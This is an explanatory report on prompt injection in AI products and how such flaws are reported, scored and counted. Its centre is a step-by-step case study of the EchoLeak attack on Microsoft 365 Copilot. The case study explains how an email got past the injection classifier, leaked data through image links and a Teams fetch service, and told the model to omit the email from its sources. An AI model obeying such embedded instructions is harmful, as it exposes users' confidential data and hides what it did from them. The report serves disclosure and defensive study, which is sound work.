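# Reporting, scoring and counting prompt injection vulnerabilities in AI products

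## Prompt injection and the vulnerability disclosure system

Prompt injection is an attack on products that run on large language models (LLMs), such as chatbots, coding assistants and "agents" that carry out tasks for a user. The attack uses text that overrides or adds to the instructions the model should follow. Someone might type this text into a chat window, or hide it in a job application as white letters on a white page. The term dates from 2022. Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), recalls coining the term, which he modelled on SQL injection. In that older attack, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command in the site's database.

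Security researchers who find a prompt injection vulnerability often report it like any other software flaw. They tell the vendor privately, the vendor fixes it, and a numbered public record follows, usually with a severity score. Vendors, researchers and government agencies developed this procedure over several decades to handle mistakes in code. It only partly fits prompt injection, which exploits a weakness in how a model processes language.

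### How an AI product assembles a prompt

The developer of an assistant that reads email writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, that state what the assistant is for, what it must not do, and which tools it may use. When the user makes a request, such as for a summary of the morning's messages, the product fetches the messages and places their text after the request. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. If the predicted text is a call to a tool that sends mail, the surrounding software sends the mail.

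Developers try to keep the parts separate by wrapping each one in tags that mark it as system text, user text or tool output. They also train the model to rank the parts by authority, so that it can use the information in an email without following instructions there. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model internally relies on the tags to tell the parts apart. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on identical passages of web text that differed only in their tags. They then applied it to the reasoning that came before the model's answers in a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probe gave those passages an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the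 user's words.

The tags made almost no difference to the result, which depended on the style of the writing. The gardening conversation was a case study on one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. The probe's readings also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe showed the least confusion about the source of the text, and 70% where it showed the most.

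Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which developers can prevent with parameterised queries. The developer sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine can never treat the text as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this fix does not work for LLMs, because an LLM does not handle data and instructions separately and only ever predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise the right instructions, mark outside text more clearly, or screen it for attacks. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee that they will fail, and David C thinks it quite possible that nothing ever will.

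### Who attacks, and who is harmed

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the product. For example, any logged-in user of REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, could reportedly get the chat assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt. The record of this flaw is filed under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the prompt injection entry in CWE, a public catalogue of software flaws. The leak harms OpsTree and the firms that run REMS, because the instructions help an attacker prepare a worse attack.

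In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text where the product will read it on someone else's behalf, and may never use the product themselves. Both David C and *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) use the example of software that assesses CVs. A candidate adds a line telling the model to favour them, so the employer gets a false assessment and better applicants lose an interview. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced this kind of attack. Until then, people had usually assumed that only the user prompts the model. The paper showed that an outsider could do so too, with attacks on real products that included Bing's GPT-4-powered chat. CIS (2026), a US security non-profit, lists documents, emails and websites as places where attackers can put the text, and *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes special Unicode characters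 that a model processes but a screen does not display.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make a model produce something its rules forbid. Willison's example is a recipe for napalm. Nobody using the product loses data. The vendor is embarrassed, and any physical harm falls on people outside the conversation.

Definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking vary. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a prompt injection if the user's text imitates a higher authority, such as the system prompt. Willison complains that many people treat the two terms as synonyms, and that developers who do so dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for someone else.

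### Three conditions for serious harm

An indirect injection may do nothing worse than make an assistant write a silly summary. It can cause a serious loss only if the assistant takes in untrusted content, such as an email from a stranger, has access to private data or powerful tools, and can send data out or act on the attacker's behalf. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a slightly narrower version, concerned with theft, that combines untrusted content, private data and external communication. David C covers the wider case, advising that if a model can call tools, its developer should consider the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do.

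As Willison recounts, GitHub's official connector for AI agents combined three abilities in a single tool: it could read public issues, which anyone can write, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes), through which the private material could leave. Data often leaves by less conspicuous routes. A product that loads an image from a web address, or merely shows the user a link to click, can pass stolen text to whoever runs the site.

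Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot (the EchoLeak case). The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Such a fix stops the attacker from collecting anything but does not make the model any harder to mislead. It also requires a vendor who controls the whole product. Users who connect tools from several suppliers can bring the three conditions together themselves, in a combination that no single vendor sold or can fix.

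### How an ordinary software flaw travels

Suppose a researcher finds an SQL injection flaw in the search box of a web shop program, in versions 3.0 to 3.4. Six abbreviations come up between the discovery of the flaw and its listing in the public databases.

| Name | What it does | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | Gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a unique number and a description | The CVE Program, an international voluntary effort with the US non-profit MITRE as secretariat |
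| CNA (CVE Numbering Authority) | Assigns CVE numbers within a defined scope | Many separate organisations: vendors, open-source projects, bug bounty firms, national response teams |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | Catalogues kinds of flaw | MITRE |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | Turns a flaw's properties into a severity score from 0 to 10 | FIRST, an international association of incident response teams |
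| NVD (National Vulnerability Database) | Adds scores and product data to CVE records | NIST, the US standards agency |
| KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) catalogue | Lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. Some vendors pay outsiders for valid reports through a bug bounty programme. If the vendor does not answer, or the flaw affects many vendors, a coordinator can step in. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. In the web shop's case, the vendor's engineers repeat the researcher's steps on version 3.4, get the same result, find the faulty line of code and correct it in version 3.5.

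The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign a CVE number. That CNA is often the vendor. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body (a "Root") decides whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root directs another CNA to assign the number, possibly a CNA of last resort, which is another of MITRE's roles. The finished record must identify at least one affected product, describe the flaw, state its type or cause, and link to a public source. It should also list the fixed versions.

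CNAs normally classify a vulnerability's type by choosing an entry from CWE, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. Prompt injection has had its own entry, CWE-1427, since 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that causes the model to fail to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. According to the entry's guidance, however, indirect injection and jailbreaking may have a different root cause and belong under a different number, so the label does not correspond exactly to the kinds of attack.

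The CNA can also attach a CVSS score, which depends on factors such as whether an attacker can attack over the network and whether the victim has to do anything. Two versions of CVSS are in use, and they can give the same flaw different scores. In a November 2026 record under the same CWE entry, Amazon scored a flaw in its hosted coding service Kiro Web at 8.8 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0.

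The record then appears in the NVD. NIST used to try to analyse every record and give it a NIST score, but it fell behind. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025. The CVE list grew by 48,171 that year, according to a count by the Cisco engineer Jerry Gamblin in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to cover every record (NIST, 2026). It now prioritises vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue, in software that the federal government uses, and in software that a US executive order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). The rest stay in the database at the lowest priority. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score when the CNA has already supplied one.

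The web shop flaw enters the KEV catalogue only if CISA has evidence that attackers are using it. CISA set up the catalogue in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to patch the listed flaws within fixed periods. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that CISA has since extended this arrangement with a new directive. On 18 June 2026, for instance, CISA (2026) added to the catalogue a missing authentication flaw in the data analysis product Splunk Enterprise. Most CVE records never come with evidence of exploitation. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first.

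### Where prompt injection fits badly

This procedure suits a flaw that is discrete, repeatable, tied to specific versions and fixable with a patch. The flaw in the web shop's search box meets all four conditions because one line of code causes it, the same search triggers it every time, it affects versions 3.0 to 3.4, and version 3.5 fixes it.

Prompt injection reports can run into trouble as early as the confirmation step, because a model does not respond the same way every time. Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injections in a web page and ran 100 attacks on an agent. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and no more than 2% of the time against the other models. An engineer who tried such an attack once would probably see nothing happen, and might close the report. The engineer cannot settle the question by reading code either. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability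 Analysis and Response* notes that the inner workings of AI systems are often opaque even to their developers.

Some products are easier to identify by version than others. The REMS record covers everything up to version 1.0.0, just as a record for the web shop would. Kiro Web is a hosted service, so Amazon's record gives a range of dates instead of version numbers and tells customers that they don't need to do anything. Ordinary hosted software raises the same difficulty, and the CVE Program has a special tag for it. The dependence on the model is new. The Kiro Web flaw arose in combination with agents running particular models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or Qwen3-coder-next. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted the people who receive the reports. To repair a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, the user's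 location and the channel, such as a website or another company's product. Most of the forms have a set field for the model's name but not for the other details.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a single flaw. The CVE Program tells CNAs to give separate numbers to vulnerabilities that a vendor can fix independently. In an AI product, a researcher could attribute a flaw to the model, which may wrongly treat text as instructions in every product that uses it, or to the one feature that lets data out of this product. According to CVE Board minutes, the program's AI working group thinks most issues arise in applications rather than models, though which cases should get a number is still disputed. A weakness in a shared model also makes more work for the person who finds it. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) described the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc.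 Two years later, Longpre and colleagues found that recipients still do not pass reports on by default, so anyone who finds a flaw common to many systems has to write to each vendor separately.

Of the disclosure system's assumptions, the one that fits AI products least well is that a patch resolves the problem. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes a software flaw. OpenAI has said that one reason to keep model security issues out of bug bounties is that they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly," in a statement quoted in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). CERT/CC finds it unclear what "fixing" would mean for AI.

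That goes too far when applied to products rather than models. The vendors on Willison's list did fix their products, in that the particular theft stopped working, and the CVE Program tells CNAs to assign numbers whether or not a fix is available. But the patch usually leaves the model as susceptible as before to injected instructions. If someone finds another way to steal data from the same product, the vendor has a new vulnerability to repair and a CNA may have a new number to assign, even though the underlying weakness is the same.

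## EchoLeak: one case from discovery to fix

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other workplace programs. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal a company's data by sending an email to one employee. The employee did not have to click on anything. The researchers called the attack EchoLeak, and Microsoft gave the vulnerability the number CVE-2025-32711.

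*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. Itay Ravia leads the team that found the flaw. The team was then called Aim Labs and is now part of the security company Cato Networks. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, works through the same attack and matches each step to the defence it got past. Reddy and Gujral relied on public material, mostly Aim's, and did not reproduce the attack, so their paper does not independently confirm it. Microsoft provided better confirmation by accepting the report and changing its product.

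### How the email reached the model

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an employee asks a question, it searches that person's mailbox, files, Teams chats and company sites for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Outsiders can't ask Copilot questions, but they can email an employee, so text they wrote can end up in the same prompt as confidential documents.

The victim of this "zero-click" attack still has to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning email in the background, but according to Ravia's more technical account, the attacker's email enters the prompt only when the employee asks Copilot something and the search retrieves it. To make retrieval likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave.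 RAG systems often cut a long text into pieces and index each by its meaning, so an email on many subjects can match many questions. Ravia reports that this worked for questions on various topics, but does not give a success rate.

Microsoft used a classifier for "cross-prompt injection attacks" (XPIA), its term for indirect prompt injection, to stop such emails before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing their instructions as if for the email's recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia thinks such classifiers are hard to train because good examples of real attacks are rare and an attack can take almost any subject, tone or language. A request to gather project documents also looks much like ordinary office mail.

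Once the email was in the prompt, the model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt, whether from a retrieved file or from earlier in the conversation, and write it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text causes the model to draw on trusted data without the user's consent. The argument for a new term is that a narrower category can lead to a more specific defence. For example, programmers developed a specific protection against stack overflows after separating them from the wider family of buffer overflows. Aim also had a commercial interest in the category, since it sold a product to guard against these violations.

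### How the data left

Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack needed another way to get data to the attacker. A web address can carry data, because requesting one sends its full text to the server it names. If Copilot's answer contained a link to the attacker's server with a secret in the address, the attacker would receive the secret when the employee clicked the link.

Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot's software removed external links from answers. The answers used Markdown, a notation for formatting text that allows several ways of writing a link. The filter missed links that put the address on a separate line, like a footnote. This gave the researchers a working attack, but the user still had to click the link.

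They removed the need for a click by replacing the link with an image. A browser loads images automatically, and the filter had the same gap for images as for links. But the page's content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images, did not include the attacker's server, so the browser blocked the request.

Many of Microsoft's own sites were on the list, and the researchers searched them for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service for previewing web content had no such requirement. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams then sent a request to the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

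The email also told its supposed reader never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

### Web flaws and model failures

| Stage | Defence in place | How the attack got past it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email enters the prompt | Only employees can query Copilot | The search combined outside email with internal documents | Product design |
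| Screening | XPIA classifier | The instructions seemed to address a person | Model (the classifier) |
| Reading the prompt | None that held | The model followed instructions in an email | Model |
| Writing the answer | Removal of external links | The filter missed a valid way of writing them | Ordinary web security |
| Loading the image | Content security policy | An approved Teams service fetched outside addresses | Ordinary web security |
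| Naming sources | References to the emails used | The model followed an instruction to omit one | Model |

Any website tester would recognize the two web security flaws. The one in Teams resembles server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to contact an address the attacker chooses. Engineers can fix both flaws in code and check the result. The model failures have no equivalent fix, for the reasons David C gives in comparing prompt injection with SQL injection.

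The theft required failures in both the model and the controls on its output. A complete link filter and a stricter image policy would have kept the secret in the employee's own chat window, even though the model would still have followed the email's instructions. If the model had ignored those instructions, it would not have put the secret in the address that Teams fetched.

Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. The only known attackers were the researchers who found it, and Willison (2025) wrote on the day of publication that the attack was an extended variant of earlier ones. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file or tightly limited what an attacker could steal, and that EchoLeak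 did neither.

### From report to publication

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that the team spent about three months taking Copilot apart to see how it worked. After finding the flaw in January 2025, Aim reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center. Microsoft reserved a CVE number on 9 April, according to the copy of the record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). It attempted a first fix that month and discovered further security issues around the vulnerability in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to the same month. On 11 June, Microsoft published its advisory and Aim published its research.

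Gruss put the total at five months and called that very long for a flaw of this kind. Gruss attributed part of the delay to the problem being new, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the vulnerability to them. If the final fix arrived in May, Copilot remained vulnerable for about four months after the report, and about another month passed before publication. Aim chose to wait until the fix was complete, because publishing after the April attempt could have told attackers about a weakness that Microsoft had not finished fixing.

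Microsoft's advisory, as copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the vulnerability as "fully mitigated" and marks it as not exploited. Users did not need to do anything, and Microsoft issued the CVE only "to provide further transparency". A spokesperson told Goldman that Aim's report had allowed Microsoft to deal with the issue before it affected customers. Aim did not know of any affected customers either.

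Customers could do little to check this themselves. The attack needed no malware, Copilot's answer would not have mentioned the email, and the request to the attacker's server could have come from Microsoft's machines instead of the employee's. Microsoft was much better placed to look for traces because it ran both Copilot and the Teams service. The CVE record provides no separate evidence. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which logs changes to the record, shows an entry of "none" for exploitation half an hour after the record appeared, too soon to reflect much investigation by anyone outside Microsoft and Aim.

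### What Microsoft repaired

A vendor can respond to an attack like EchoLeak by blocking the route the data takes out. Microsoft could stop the Teams service from fetching outside addresses, or remove it from the list of approved image sources. Either change would stop every attack that depends on that service, whatever the email says, but not attacks that send data out another way.

Filtering emails is less certain. Microsoft could train the classifier to catch emails like Aim's, but an attacker can keep rewording an email until it gets through. Filtering links is easier because Markdown has a limited number of ways to write a link, and an engineer can cover them all.

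Neither measure removes the underlying weakness, which is that text from a stranger's email can act as an instruction. Gruss told Goldman that the alternative to adding controls case by case is a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly, either in the model or in the software around it.

Public evidence suggests that Microsoft blocked some routes by which data could leave Copilot and added filters. Its spokesperson said only that the company had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images out of content from outside the organisation. Microsoft's patches also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts. Neither source specifies whether Microsoft changed the Teams service.

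Reddy and Gujral list four measures in a table that would have prevented the automatic theft of data: a list of permitted addresses, a stricter content security policy, a controlled proxy for images and human approval. The first three stop data from leaving. They rate excluding outside email by default as insufficient in the table, but argue in the text that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. They ran no experiments that could settle the matter, but the argument in the text is stronger, because the model cannot follow instructions in an email that never enters the prompt. Excluding outside email would make the assistant less useful, however, since people often want an answer that draws on both a client's email and their own files.

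The paper also proposes marking outside text with tags, but this may not be enough, because Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on style than on tags.

Eighteen months after EchoLeak, the same team showed how much of the problem remained. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published on 3 December, presents three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, summarises them. All three begin like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot retrieves when the employee asks an ordinary question, and Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of them. They differ in how the data gets out:

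- Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched it. Microsoft patched this on 15 November 2026.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing later opened the link. Microsoft patched this on 11 November.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server, despite restrictions meant to keep that code off the network. Microsoft patched this on 17 September.

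The Bing attack nearly repeats EchoLeak, using a different Microsoft service. The other two attacks use Copilot's abilities to create files and run code. In June 2026, between the two disclosures, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another data theft from the same product that took one click.

Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but Microsoft patched all three flaws. ReLeak shows that the 2025 fix left Copilot open to instructions in a stranger's email. It does not show that the fix failed, because none of the three attacks uses the Teams service.

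### A fix on the vendor's servers

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could repair it for every customer at once. This is an advantage over the web shop program in the earlier example, where each shop stays vulnerable until its owner installs version 3.5. But customers had no way to protect themselves before the fix, because as far as Ravia knows, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

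Outsiders can check a repair to the web shop by installing versions 3.4 and 3.5, running the same search on both and comparing the code. They cannot do this with Copilot, because Microsoft replaced the vulnerable version and never distributed a copy. They can only try the old attack on the current service. If it fails, they will not know whether Microsoft blocked the route by which data leaked, whether the classifier now recognises that particular email, or whether the model happened not to follow the instructions that time. Reddy and Gujral plan to build an open-source imitation of Copilot for such testing, but testing it cannot show what Microsoft changed in Copilot itself.

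### What the CVE record contains

The short public record of CVE-2025-32711 is titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". Its one-sentence description attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists a score of 7.5 from the NVD. A tag identifies Copilot as a hosted service, and the affected version field contains only a dash.

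The description does not mention an email, the link filter or Teams. The title does not distinguish this flaw from others in the same product, since Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* uses the same words for a later one. The record gives the publication date, but not the date Microsoft received the report or the fact that the first fix was incomplete. Readers have to find those details in Goldman's article or the case study.

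Microsoft first classified the flaw as command injection (CWE-77), as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows. By February 2026 the classification had changed to CWE-74, a broad category for injection of all kinds, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*. Microsoft used neither CWE-1427, the dedicated entry for prompt injection, nor the phrase "prompt injection" in the description, so anyone who searches the records for either will miss one of the best-known prompt injection cases.

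The single number also covers several flaws. Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main attack and says the team found others. The three ReLeak attacks, by contrast, each received a number, though two of those records were still empty when Cato published.

Other databases copy the CVE record and add their own advice, which can be wrong when the record contains so little. In March 2026, about ten months after the fix, an automated analysis in vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* (2026) gave an example of an attacker typing a command into Copilot's chat, which an outsider cannot do. The page also listed no patch and urged readers to act within 24 to 48 hours.

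## Where researchers can report, and what vendors accept

Aim could report EchoLeak because Microsoft has a security response centre that takes reports from outsiders. Many AI companies don't have one. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36%) gave outsiders no way to report any kind of vulnerability.

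### A survey of 264 vendors

The researchers took their sample from the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, maintains for nine AI categories. The sample includes model makers, coding assistants and data science platforms, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website. They searched bug bounty platforms, search engines, each company's website and its security.txt file, a standard file for publishing a reporting address, to find the company's reporting policy. Of the 168 companies with a reporting channel, most ran a bug bounty (40% of the full sample). Another 16% of the full sample accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 companies offered only an email address or something similar.

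Only 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Piao, Li and Woods split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic, such as an eligible vulnerability or a reason for exclusion. To check consistency, two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two people always agree.

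The policies treated different AI issues very differently:

| Issue | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

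These percentages are based on very small numbers. Prompt injection came up only 14 times in a survey of 264 vendors, and if two of the four policies that exclude it changed to accept it, the share accepting it would rise from 71% to 86%. The study also uses a single label for prompt injection, so the counts do not show how many vendors accept the indirect kind. Vendors may still accept reports of AI vulnerabilities when their policies do not mention them. For example, the policy of Cursor, a coding assistant, does not mention them, but Cursor has fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code.

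Vendors usually accept an issue described by what the attacker gains, such as another customer's data, and often refuse one described by the model's output. This broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure. A researcher with a finding like EchoLeak would therefore do better to report it as unauthorised access to data than as prompt injection. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under "information disclosure".

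### Three approaches to AI reports

Piao, Li and Woods sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors "proactive" because these vendors explain in their policies where to send AI reports. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and describe what qualifies, often with testing guides or examples. Another 29, among them Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub at the time, direct AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.

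The largest group is the 115 "silent" vendors, whose policies do not mention AI. Of these, 49 use a bug bounty platform whose forms now include AI categories, so a researcher can file a prompt injection report without knowing whether the vendor will consider it.

Of the other 103 vendors, 96 have no reporting channel and have not taken any position on AI flaws in particular, so the study's label for the whole group, "restrictive", is misleading for most of them. Only seven vendors expressly refused AI reports, and one of them, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary.

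Only 33 bug bounty programs published what they paid for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. No program offered more for an AI vulnerability than its top award for a conventional one.

The researchers compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. More than half concerned what was in or out of scope. The first came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Three vendors made changes in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023, at least twenty in 2024 and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. According to the study, Asana accepted prompt injection reports in 2020, but that date is doubtful because Willison coined the term two years later.

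The policies do not closely match the AI failures that reach the public. Piao, Li and Woods linked about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to vendors in their sample. Toxic, discriminatory or false output accounted for 41% of those entries, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so a data theft that a vendor fixes quietly may never appear in it. The mismatch is therefore only weak evidence that vendors are looking for the wrong flaws.

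### Reasons for refusing a report

Vendors wrote many of their exclusions for jailbreaks and strange answers, where the person who causes the problem also sees the result. In indirect injection, the attacker and the victim are different people, so several of the usual reasons for rejecting a report don't apply.

Google rejects jailbreak reports because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". That reason does not apply to EchoLeak, in which the attacker had no session with Copilot and took the company's data through an employee's session.

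Seven vendors exclude results that come from expected behaviour. Skyscanner, for instance, considers some problems "acceptable behavior from LLM models". This does not excuse a product that gives a model both confidential files and a way to send them to a stranger. A model can be expected to follow instructions in its prompt some of the time, whoever wrote them, and that may excuse the model. But users who ask for a summary of their email do not expect the assistant to send out their files.

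The most common objection, which eight vendors make, is that the researcher has not demonstrated real impact. Requiring such a demonstration is fair for indirect injection too, and a researcher can provide one by setting up attacker and victim accounts and showing that data passes from one to the other. However, impact depends on the tools a customer has connected. An injection that achieves nothing in the vendor's default set-up may be serious for a company that has given the assistant access to its payroll.

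Five vendors exclude attacks that a researcher cannot reproduce, because an attack that rarely works is hard to confirm and its fix is hard to test. If an attack works half the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. If it works 2% of the time, the engineer needs about 150 tries for a 95% chance, and a similar number to gain any confidence in a fix. The rate matters much less to an attacker, who can send an indirect injection to many targets. A malicious email that works 2% of the time and reaches 1,000 assistants would succeed about 20 times.

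Two vendors, one of them OpenAI, objected that they could not patch the problem. The EchoLeak fix showed that this is a poor reason to reject a report about a product. The phrase in the study's title comes from a similar argument by Google, which the study cites as a reason for putting content problems out of scope. But Google's sentence appears in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, where it introduces a programme that accepts reports of abuse. Google argues there that the right response to such a report is often to protect a feature against large-scale misuse rather than disable it.

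Four vendors exclude problems they consider low-risk. GitHub describes its decision as a trade-off between security and usability. Such a trade-off can be reasonable for indirect injection, but customers need to know about it because they bear the loss from the vendor's decision.

### Current rules at four large vendors

OpenAI has changed its position since the survey. In March 2026, it opened a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts attacks in which someone else's text takes over a user's agent (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic last updated its main bounty policy in May 2026 and has a separate scheme for jailbreaks, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* gives the rules for its consumer assistant. Google has set up a dedicated AI programme, described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program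 pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

| Vendor | Is indirect injection in scope? | Proof required | Published rewards | Where safety reports go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, if it causes a harmful action or leaks sensitive data | Must work at least 50% of the time | No amounts in the announcement | Safety Bug Bounty; jailbreaks only in occasional private campaigns |
| Anthropic | Not named | Reproducible steps and a working proof of concept | Up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak; $100 for some minor cases | A separate email address, or the jailbreak scheme |
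| Google | Yes, for harmful actions such as unlocking a door | Harm or a security breach | Up to $20,000 or $30,000, depending on the report | Google invites reports of content problems but excludes them from the programme |
| Microsoft | Yes, if it affects someone other than the attacker | Must work on the latest version and be at least moderately severe | $250 to $30,000 | The same portal, under "AI derived harm" |

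OpenAI's threshold is the most exact, and it is demanding. The ordinary injections that Ye and colleagues tested would have missed it, since they succeeded 26% of the time against the most vulnerable model. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how many attempts a researcher must make, which matters for attacks near the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a more than one-in-three chance of succeeding at least five times in ten tries. For other harmful actions by its agents, OpenAI instead requires a report to show "plausible and material harm".

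Anthropic's policy is less clear. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations as issues of "model content and responses", but does not specify whether an injected instruction belongs with them or with flaws in code. Anthropic has paid for at least one report of indirect injection. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan hid instructions in places that coding agents read on GitHub, such as the titles of proposed changes. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub all paid bounties, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so counts based on those records miss these flaws.

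Google's programme probably excludes injections that only change what a model says to the person using it, and accepts those that harm someone else. That would explain why SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among the exclusions, while OODA Loop gives two examples of injections that qualify, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that emails a summary of someone's messages to the attacker. Microsoft makes the same distinction explicitly. It also does not normally pay for leaks of a system prompt, so the REMS flaw would probably have earned nothing there, even though it has its own CVE record.

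Microsoft's award depends on how it classifies the result of an attack. A critical flaw in Copilot can earn up to $30,000 as code injection, $12,000 as information disclosure or $8,000 as "inference manipulation", the category closest to prompt injection. A report that fits several categories earns only the highest award, which gives researchers a reason to test whether an attack that manipulates the model can also expose data or run code.

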